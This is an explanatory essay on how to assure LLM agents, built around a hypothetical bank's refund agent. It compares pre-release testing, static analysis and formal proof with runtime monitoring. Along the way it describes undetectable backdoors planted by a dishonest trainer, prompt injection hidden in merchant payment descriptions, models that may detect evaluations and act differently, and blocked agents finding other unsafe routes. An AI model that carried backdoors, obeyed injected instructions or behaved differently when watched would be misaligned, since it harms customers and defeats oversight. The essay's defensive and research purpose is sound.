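# Runtime monitoring and static analysis of probabilistic AI systems: drift, anomalous queries and behavioural baselines

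## What static analysis, testing and runtime monitoring examine

Runtime monitoring means observing a computer system in use and comparing its behaviour with a rule or a baseline. Engineers usually combine it with checks before release, chiefly testing and static analysis. An AI system built on a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and many government agencies and researchers now argue that checks before release cannot give enough assurance about such a system, so someone must also monitor it in use.

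The strength of that argument depends largely on what "static" means. In software engineering, static analysis means examining a program, model or configuration without running it. The simplest tools search source code for suspicious patterns, and the most ambitious prove mathematically that a program has a stated property. Writing on AI policy often uses "static" more broadly, for any one-time check before release, including tests that run the system. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to validate AI agents, uses it this way when it describes runtime assurance as filling a gap that "static testing cannot close once systems adapt in the field". A June 2026 news release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announcing a mathematical proof about the limits of AI security, is looser still. It opposes a "one and done" security model based on guardrails,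 which are filters and refusal rules that operate on live prompts and are static only in the sense that nobody updates them.

Readers can easily mistake an argument against one of these methods for an argument against another. For example, reading the code might reveal a fault that a month of testing missed. From here on, "static analysis" has only its narrow sense, and "pre-release check" covers static analysis, formal proof and testing. The claims just quoted about testing and one-time assurance are about pre-release checks.

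### A bank's customer-service agent

A hypothetical example illustrates the other terms. A bank uses an agent for customer service. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The bank's agent reads account records, answers questions and can issue refunds, and it handles 100,000 sessions a day. One of the bank's rules is that the agent must find the disputed charge in the customer's own account before issuing a refund.

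The agent is non-deterministic, meaning it can give different outputs for the same visible input. This can happen because the software picks words partly at random or because something the customer can't see has changed. Each session leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls. A rule-based monitor checks the trace against a written rule, such as the one about disputed charges. A statistical monitor compares recent behaviour with a behavioural baseline, a recorded description of normal queries, outputs, tool calls or data flows. An anomaly is any departure from the baseline, whether or not it is harmful.

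Data drift is a change in the distribution of a system's inputs after deployment, as when the bank raises its overdraft fee and questions about overdrafts triple. Concept drift is a change in the right answer to the same input. If the bank shortens its refund window from 60 days to 30, customers may ask exactly what they asked before, but the right answer will be different. Data poisoning occurs when someone deliberately alters the data a system learns from or retrieves in order to change its behaviour, for example by inserting a false refund rule into the bank's help articles.

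### What a code scan finds

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for the software around an agent. The scanner treats function inputs and the model's own output as untrusted and follows them through the code of each tool. It reports a problem if the data can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command, and lowers its confidence that there is a problem if the code cleans the data on the way. It also looks for exposed passwords and for connections with wider permissions than they should have. At the bank, a scan like this could catch a refund tool that pastes the model's text directly into a database query, or a settings file that lets the agent write to records it only needs to read.

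On 22 code samples containing 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10. The whole scan takes about a second. Zhang and colleagues built both the benchmark and the tool, so the score probably overstates the scanner's accuracy. The scanner does not follow data from one function into another. It also never runs the agent, so it can show that a malicious message has a path to the database, but not whether the model would act on the message.

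*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes extending static analysis beyond code to an agent's prompts, workflow and tool schemas (the machine-readable descriptions of what each tool accepts), using a shop's refunds as an example. One check tests whether a refund request is well formed, for instance with an amount above zero and no greater than the order total. Another tests whether each value in the request comes from a legitimate source, such as an earlier lookup, so that the agent cannot refund an order number it made up. A third tests whether the refund tool becomes reachable too early. For this, the analyser deliberately overestimates the range of situations the agent could get into, and flags any path on which a refund is possible before the required evidence exists.

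A warning of this kind means that the configuration permits a bad run, but how often the agent would take that path can't be determined from the configuration. Barke and Murali are setting out a research agenda, and they report no detection rates for these wider checks.

### What a test suite finds

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs before release and compares the results with the expected ones. It lets the bank observe the agent's behaviour, but only in cases the bank has arranged, and one run of each case gives rather little information. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested a range of models on 507 business tasks, running each task twenty times. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 44 tasks and failed every time on 77. On the other 386, about three quarters of the total, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Another model, Kimi-K3, solved 93.89% of the tasks at least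 once, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all twenty runs was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate on that stricter measure, at 47.53%.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the tests, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. The bank would then report separate figures for how often the agent completes the task, how consistently it treats equivalent requests, how often it follows policy, how many forbidden actions it attempts, and how many of those the safeguards stop. The bank should also set its minimum acceptable results before the runs start, so that it is not tempted to accept whatever the agent scored.

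Testing can miss rare faults because it covers far fewer sessions than real use. Suppose the bank writes 2,000 test sessions and runs each twenty times. Those 40,000 runs amount to less than half a day of real use. A fault that occurs in one session in 100,000 would appear about once a day in service, but the chance that it never appears in 40,000 independent runs is (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000, or about 67%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that test sessions resemble real ones.

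### What a monitor finds

A monitor examines real sessions, and can examine all of them if the bank can afford it. Barke and Murali trace one session in their shop example. The agent looks up order 4821, and the monitor records that the customer has logged in, that the order exists and that the item has not been sent back. The agent then consults the returns policy, and the monitor records an open obligation to verify receipt of the item before any refund. When the agent tries to refund 127 anyway, the monitor compares the required status with the actual one and blocks the call. The agent then replans and asks for confirmation of the return.

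The bank could enforce its disputed-charge rule in the same way. A monitor with only that rule would not detect an agent misquoting the overdraft fee, because the rule doesn't mention fees. A statistical monitor might detect problems that no rule covers, for example by flagging a rise in refunds from 2% of sessions to 6% in an afternoon. The rise alone wouldn't show whether the extra refunds were wrong, because a billing error that affected thousands of customers would have the same effect.

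### The official case for monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes the fullest official case for runtime monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). In it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why evaluation before release is not enough. AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, evaluators mostly work in controlled settings that leave out much of what real users do, and conditions change once a system is in service. They add that some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside one. They conclude that monitoring should complement pre-release evaluation and that its findings should be used to improve the tests.

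Their definition of monitoring is much wider than the definition of runtime monitoring above. It covers any measurement made after release, from field studies to incident reports, and its six categories range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. A bank could do much of this monitoring without installing anything that blocks a refund.

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as specialists from federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its three attendance figures, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into themes. This is a reasonable way to find out what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure whether monitoring works, and their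 comments offer little reassurance that it does. The report calls best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". Participants wanted standards, performance baselines and thresholds for action, and one said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They also had trouble detecting drift. Reliable labels for correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or never come.

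In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom made a similar recommendation in joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It warns that an agent may take different actions even when two prompts appear identical, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text given to the model, and changing inputs from the environment. It recommends runtime monitoring that uses rules or behavioural baselines and can raise alerts or pause the agent.

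The same guidance criticises "static" permission checks, using the word in yet another sense. A static check happens once, when the system starts up, and the system relies on the result from then on. In one scenario, similar to the invented bank, an organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps using its stale permission to reach account functions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise verifying authorisation for each request.

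The scenario is a good reason to check permissions at the moment of action, but it does not support the claim that static analysis fails on AI. The failure has little to do with variable outputs, since an ordinary deterministic program that stored its permissions the same way would be open to the same attack. A reviewer could also have spotted the flaw in the design before release.

### The argument in four premises

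Put together, the case for runtime monitoring has this form:

1. The outputs of AI systems vary, even for the same visible input.
2. Pre-release checks cannot cover that variation.
3. Systems and their inputs change after release.
4. Monitors can detect harmful departures in use, in time and at a bearable cost.

These claims rest on very different kinds of evidence. Direct measurements clearly show that outputs vary, since GPT-5.2 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at each of 386 tasks.

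Whether pre-release checks can cover the variation depends on the check and on the property. Testing samples behaviour, so it will miss rare faults. But if the bank's refund tool refuses any amount over £200 and the agent has no other way to move money, the tool's programmers can establish by examining it that the limit holds whatever the model outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence in a system. They call for a thorough understanding of the system's internal design and operation. So showing that testing is insufficient does not by itself justify monitoring.

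Whether and how a system changes after release depends on the deployment, so each operator has to find out from its own records. The change may come from outside, like the bank's new overdraft fee, or from the agent itself. Barke and Murali point out that an agent may revise its own memory, plans or instructions, in which case the agent running in June may differ somewhat from the one the bank analysed in March. A bank could reduce such changes by freezing the model, the tools and the help articles, but it couldn't stop its customers' behaviour from changing.

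The last premise is the most important and has the least support. Someone could accept the other three and conclude only that the bank has a problem, or that it shouldn't let the agent issue refunds at all. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on agents. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps, and blocking an unsafe step doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task correctly. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence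 "very low", the lowest grade on their scale, for seven of the field's nine main claims.

Reviewing false alarms is a separate difficulty, and a serious one at the bank's volume. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless session in a hundred, staff would have to clear about 1,000 such sessions a day before the refunds went out.

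## Whether variable outputs defeat static checks

Unpredictable answers do not necessarily prevent engineers from checking an agent in advance. Engineers can prove properties of systems that behave randomly, and operators can remove much of a language model's randomness if they accept the trade-offs. Rao and colleagues list non-determinism among their reasons for monitoring AI systems after release, but it is a weaker argument against checking them beforehand than it sounds.

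### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with made-up scores for a customer-support agent that has received a refund request. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, a 20.2% chance of escalating the case, a 14.2% chance of asking a question and a 1.9% chance of denying the request. At 0.5, the chance of a lookup rises to 86.9% and the chance of a denial falls to 0.1%.

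The software chooses among these by drawing a number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.5 falls in the first 63.7% of the range, so the agent looks up the order. A draw of 0.7 falls in the next part of the range, so the agent escalates. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so an operator can make this step repeatable by fixing the seed. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

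Much of the variation that customers see comes from changes in the model's input rather than from random sampling. Besides the customer's message, the model receives the bank's instructions, the conversation so far, stored notes about the customer, help articles and a list of tools. The same sentence typed on Monday and on Tuesday may therefore be a small part of two quite different inputs. The same account lookup can also return "pending" in the morning and "settled" in the afternoon. To repeat a session exactly, the bank would have to replay the stored context and the recorded tool results as well as fix the random seed.

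An agent also magnifies small differences. An instruction to look up an order differs by only a few tokens from one to escalate the case, and the tool's result goes into the next prompt. Two sessions that are identical until a single token differs can end with one customer getting a refund and the other waiting for human staff.

### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Because of rounding, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero and with an unchanged context, when the answer should always be the same. The model adds up very long lists of numbers for each token, and computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1.

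*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation in outputs to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this is enough to swap them, and the texts diverge from there. Many engineers had blamed the hardware, reasoning that thousands of processor cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of the additions unpredictable too. The company's researchers rejected this explanation. They ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor 1,000 times and got results that were identical down to the last bit.

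Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant software, which adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

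This was one prompt on one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence of how much other systems vary. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are also correct. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often the effect changes an answer. Changing only the load on a server altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Batching isn't the only numerical cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when every request was sent alone, so that no batch could interfere, answers could still differ depending on whether the server reused stored work from an earlier prompt.

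Making outputs repeatable used to slow models down much more than it does now. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. SGLang's developers also added a seed for each request, so that answers can be repeatable at temperatures above zero too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request that needed determinism cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower software. By November 2026, however, Xin and colleagues had batch-invariant servers running at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times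 for the servers' built-in deterministic modes.

A bank that runs its own model can now remove the numerical variation by using a few per cent more computing time, but a bank that rents one usually can't, because it doesn't control the provider's servers.

### Proofs about random systems

If the bank leaves the randomness in, it can still prove things about the agent before release, using probabilistic model checking. An engineer describes the system as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. The engineer then writes the property to check in a formal language, such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A program called a model checker computes the exact probability that the property holds.

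For a small system, an analyst can easily calculate the probability of failure without running the agent, even though each attempt is random. If the bank's account lookup fails 10% of the time and the agent tries up to three times, the lookup as a whole fails only when all three attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The result depends on a measured value for the 10% failure rate and on the three attempts failing independently, and the calculation can establish neither. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that independence is often an unreasonable assumption, because components share an environment and tend to fail together. Suppose half of the bank's lookup failures come from database outages that outlast all three attempts. Then the agent fails about 5% of the time, fifty times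 as often as the simple calculation suggests. An engineer who knows about the outages can add them to the model and get the right answer, but the proof still applies only to the model. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that formal proofs in general apply to a description of the product rather than to the product in the real world.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied the method to language models on a small scale in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. They used a game in which a language model steers across a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it, and a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Their tool queries the model for its move in every square it could reach, builds a Markov chain from the replies, and passes it to a model checker, which computes the exact probability of a bad outcome. The tool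 has to query the model, so this is a pre-release check but not static analysis in the narrow sense. The researchers fixed the model's seed to make its replies repeatable, because their software gave them no access to the token probabilities. They suggest that such access might let them check a randomly behaving model as well.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), does model the random choice of words. It treats every possible partial text as a state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. To limit this growth, Gross and colleagues kept only the likeliest tokens at each step, up to 15 of them, stopping once they had covered 80% of the probability. Checking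 the next five tokens after "The player won because" for the model Mistral-7B still took about 255,000 states and more than 13 hours of computing. The computed probability of a continuation that leaned towards male terms was 3.65%, but that figure is exact only for the trimmed-down process. If the kept tokens cover just 80% of the probability at each of the five steps, they account for 0.8^5, or about a third, of the total probability of the model's possible continuations.

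A refund dispute is much longer than five tokens, so nobody should expect this technique to certify the bank's agent. The technique is limited by the number of possible texts, not by the fact that outputs are probabilistic.

A more promising approach is to model the agent's actions rather than its words. Dantas and colleagues recommend stating safety rules for agents as probabilities, for example that less than 1% of the time, an agent reads data without first authenticating the user. A model checker could then test the rule against a Markov chain that an engineer has estimated from recorded sessions. Only one of the studies they reviewed dealt with probabilistic safety, so this is mostly a proposal. The results would also be limited by the sample of sessions used to estimate the chain.

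### A repeatable agent can still surprise its owner

If the bank instead makes its agent fully repeatable, with a fixed seed, batch-invariant software and a frozen set of help articles, anyone who replays a session gets the same result. This helps the bank investigate complaints, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend such runs for diagnosis. But the bank still can't learn from a replay how the agent will respond to a message that no one has sent before.

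When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their test sentence with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock", the probability of male-leaning text changed considerably from one word to the next. They computed these probabilities rather than estimating them from samples, so sampling error can't explain the differences. A repeatable agent could be just as sensitive to wording, answering one phrasing of a question correctly every time and another incorrectly every time.

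Conventional software also fails unpredictably. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA point out that a program doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and for any given input it is either right or wrong. It fails at unpredictable moments because its inputs are unpredictable. The paper's pessimistic conclusions about testing, like those of Littlewood and Strigini in the same year, long predate language models and don't depend on randomness inside the program.

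### Opacity and open-ended inputs

If randomness isn't what defeats checks before release, something else about AI agents must be. There are three candidates, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish from randomness: nobody can work out the model's behaviour from its internal workings, customers can type anything, and nobody has written down exactly what counts as a good answer.

Neither opacity nor open-ended inputs alone prevents static checks. The language model on the ice was as opaque as any other, but there were only 16 squares, so the researchers could test it on every square it might reach. The model at the bank can send the refund tool any amount, but the tool's programmers can still prove that it enforces its £200 limit.

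The serious difficulty is that the bank can't try every message and also can't work out from the model's internals how the agent would treat the ones it hasn't tried. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, calls language models "stochastic, non-deterministic, and continually updated", but he thinks formal verification before release is impractical because their reasoning is opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby also blame opacity, and they give some idea of how much assurance it takes away. If reviewers have examined a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then a period of testing without failure makes it likely that the system will run without failure for another ten times as long. Reviewers who can't understand the design have no basis for that confidence, so they can't extrapolate that far from the tests.

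The lack of a written specification is a problem, but it isn't a reason to prefer monitoring to static analysis. Until someone defines "helpful", nobody can prove that an agent gives helpful answers, mark a test of whether it does, or write the rule that a rule-based monitor needs.

Randomness changes the form of the bank's claim from "never" to "less than once in 10,000 sessions", and it means the bank has to run a test several times to find out how the agent handles a particular case. The second premise of the official argument, that checks before release cannot cover what an agent might do, is therefore largely right for the model itself, but mostly for a reason other than the first premise, since it would hold even for a perfectly repeatable agent. A bank that set the temperature to zero would still need a monitor.

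### How much a clean test shows

Most of the model's behaviour can't be proved correct, so the bank has to rely on samples. If each session fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula Butler and Finelli use for ordinary software. The formula applies whether a failure comes from the model's randomness or from an unusual customer, as long as the bank draws each test independently from the sessions it will face in use.

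To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 run in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 runs, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. The same sum works backwards. If the bank runs n tests and none fails, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At 100,000 sessions a day, this is what clean tests would establish:

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows |
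|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The last column gives upper bounds on failures per day, not predictions. After 10,000 clean tests, the true number might be zero, but we can't rule out 30. A single failure in those tests would raise the bound to about 47.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows nothing else about a system, a period of operation without failure gives an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. The bank handles 10,000 sessions in under two and a half hours. By this reasoning, 10,000 tests without a failure would give it an even chance of getting through that many sessions without one, and about a 9% chance of getting through a full day's sessions.

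Testing the most critical systems thoroughly enough would take too long. Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a military command system whose total running time in testing grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

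A bank can tolerate far more failures than an airline, and 300,000 simulated sessions may well be within its budget. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stress in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the marking of results could be trusted. The bank would face the second problem immediately, because 300,000 transcripts are too many for people to read. If it uses an automatic marker that misses half of all wrong refunds, 10,000 apparently clean tests are consistent with up to 60 failures a day instead of 30.

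Repeated runs can also make a sample look larger than it is. Running the 2,000 test sessions from the earlier example twenty times each gives 40,000 samples of the model's randomness but only 2,000 samples of what customers write. If the agent were fully repeatable, nineteen of every twenty runs would add no information. For a fault that depends on the customer's wording, 40,000 clean runs are consistent with as many as 150 failures a day.

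All of these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the tester must know how often each kind of input occurs in service and draw the tests at random in those proportions. Suppose the bank's staff write their test messages in tidy English, but 2% of real sessions come from customers who mix two languages. The tests include nothing like those 2,000 sessions a day. If the agent mishandles one in ten of them, it makes 200 mistakes a day, while the bank's test report gives an upper bound of 30 a day.

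Drawing the tests from last month's real sessions would correct this if next month's customers write similar messages. It would not help much against a fraudster, who isn't a random draw from the customers and will keep trying messages until one works.

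## What can and cannot be proved before release

A fraudster who keeps trying new messages may eventually find one that causes a failure the tests missed, but a valid proof rules out that failure for every possible message. The bank would therefore like to prove as much as it can about its agent before release. Engineers can prove strong properties of the ordinary code around a language model and some properties of small neural networks, but they can prove almost nothing useful about the language model itself.

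### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit on proofs about software is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will never issue a refund above £500.

A perfect checker for the refund property is impossible because it could also be used to determine whether a program ever stops running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Suppose a programmer had a perfect checker and wanted to know whether some other program, which issues no refunds, ever stops. She could add a line at the end of that program that refunds £501, then run the checker on the result. The extended program would break the refund rule if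 and only if the original program stops, so the checker would answer her question.

Many proofs about particular programs are still possible. A tool can return "don't know" in hard cases, or reject some safe programs by mistake, as Barke and Murali's analyser would when it overestimates what an agent might do. Engineers can also write programs to be easy to check. Program verification is common enough to support an annual contest, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th edition.

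Rice's theorem is also a poor argument that AI models in particular can't be verified. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and then stops, and only finitely many prompts are short enough for it to accept. A computer could in principle try them all, but there are far too many for that to be practical.

### Proofs about neural networks

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known general method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90.

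*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that illustrates the difficulty of verifying neural networks. Its networks encode logic puzzles. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) can represent the condition "A or B or not C", with an output of 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it doesn't. To prove that such a network never produces a certain output, a verifier has to prove that no combination of true and false satisfies every condition in the puzzle. Deciding whether a satisfying combination exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

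NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifiers are often much faster. The leading ones calculate rough bounds on the output and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so the first bound on the sum is 2, which is too high. The verifier then splits the range at x = 0.5. The second term is 0 when x is at least 0.5, and the first is 0 when x is below 0.5, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property. In a larger network, the verifier may need to split on many units, and each split can double the number of cases.

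Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

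The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Some of the 18 problems about it involved changing one pixel. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Qwen3-235B, the model that produced 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has 235 billion, about 1,700 times as many as the image classifier.

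The properties are also simple. Most have the form "if the inputs stay within these ranges, the output stays within that one". A typical one is that small changes to an image don't change its label. Another benchmark uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The task is to check whether their advice is right across whole ranges of positions and speeds.

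The winner's 94% success rate does not predict results on other networks, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose problems and time limits to suit a contest. One of these people ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and the tool failed to settle 5% of them. On the hardest classifier, it failed on 14%. That classifier labelled 85% of the test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% of the images that the label was right and would stay the same under small changes to the image. Developers had trained all six classifiers specifically to make such proofs possible.

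Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from one tool in 2026 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A year earlier, they had found that rounding errors, like those that make language models' answers vary, caused some inputs to violate a property on one machine but not on another. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

The benchmark closest to the bank's needs involves two small text filters, one that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human and one that deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and its known rephrasings, and tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. Kaulen and colleagues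 suggest that verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems. The bank could use one to pass fraud reports to staff. But the proof wouldn't cover a rephrasing whose list fell outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A bank that buys a model or pays a contractor to train one also has to consider sabotage, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will reveal.

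They gave two main constructions. The first gives a classifier a hidden check for a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which it misbehaves. This works for any classifier, as long as secure digital signatures exist, which online banking also assumes. Someone who could read the model's internals might still notice the check.

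The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the model's parameters and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the result is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained model. The proof assumes that certain problems related to cryptography are hard to solve, and it covers only simple learning methods based on random features, not the training of large language models.

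These results still stand despite later scanners. Researchers usually test a scanner on models backdoored by ordinary methods, such as poisoned training data, and a scanner that finds those backdoors may still miss one designed with cryptography. Scanning a language model may still be useful despite the theorem, since most attackers may well use ordinary methods. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, but their proofs apply only to tasks with a particular mathematical structure. A bank can reasonably scan the model it buys, but a clean scan doesn't prove that the model is safe.

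### Proving the code around the model

The case for static methods is much stronger when engineers use them to prove that a model's mistakes can't do certain kinds of damage, rather than that the model behaves well. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this by surrounding an AI component with simpler, conventionally engineered guards, so that assuring the whole system requires only weak assumptions about the AI. They admit that this is hard for a self-driving car, because a guard needs its own AI to recognise other vehicles. It is easier for the bank, because ordinary code can read the amount of a refund.

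Suppose the bank replaces its £200 limit with a rule that no refund above £500 goes out without a staff member's approval. For each disputed charge, the refund tool stores R, the amount refunded so far, and A, the most it may refund. A is £500 until a member of staff raises it, and nobody can lower it. When the agent requests a refund of x, the tool pays only if

x > 0 and R + x ≤ A

and then adds x to R. At the start, R is 0, so it is below A. No payment can take it above A, and raising A can't break the rule either. R therefore never exceeds A, whatever the model outputs. The proof would hold even for a model with an undetectable backdoor.

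The condition includes the running total R so that the agent can't refund £900 in two halves. It requires x to be positive because a "refund" of minus £1,000 would lower R and allow a much larger refund later. The tool must also finish one request about a charge before it starts the next, or it could check two simultaneous requests while R is still 0.

The proof also requires that the agent can't change A or move money in any other way. This requirement applies least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the permissions it needs for its job. An analyst can check it statically by listing every operation the agent's credentials allow. The list must also include what the agent can do indirectly. For example, an agent that can't write to the payments database can still get round the limit if it can call a reporting tool that writes to it.

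The agent needs permission to issue refunds, and least privilege can't separate good uses of that permission from bad ones. If the agent wrongly refunded £500 in each of the bank's 100,000 daily sessions, the bank would lose £50 million in a day without the agent breaking the rule. Engineers could prove in the same way that refunds stay under a daily cap, but the cap would also delay legitimate refunds after a large billing error.

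### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Information-flow control extends this approach from amounts of money to sources of data. The bank's agent reads text from strangers, such as the descriptions merchants attach to card payments. A merchant could hide an instruction in one of these descriptions, such as an instruction to send a refund to a different account. Hiding instructions in data that an agent reads is called prompt injection.

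In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, deals with this by using two language models. The first model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps and the tools to use. The second model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an email address. Conventional software then runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

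A malicious payment description therefore can't add a step to the program. It might still make the second model return the wrong account number, but the software would label that number as untrusted, and the bank's policy could block refunds to untrusted numbers.

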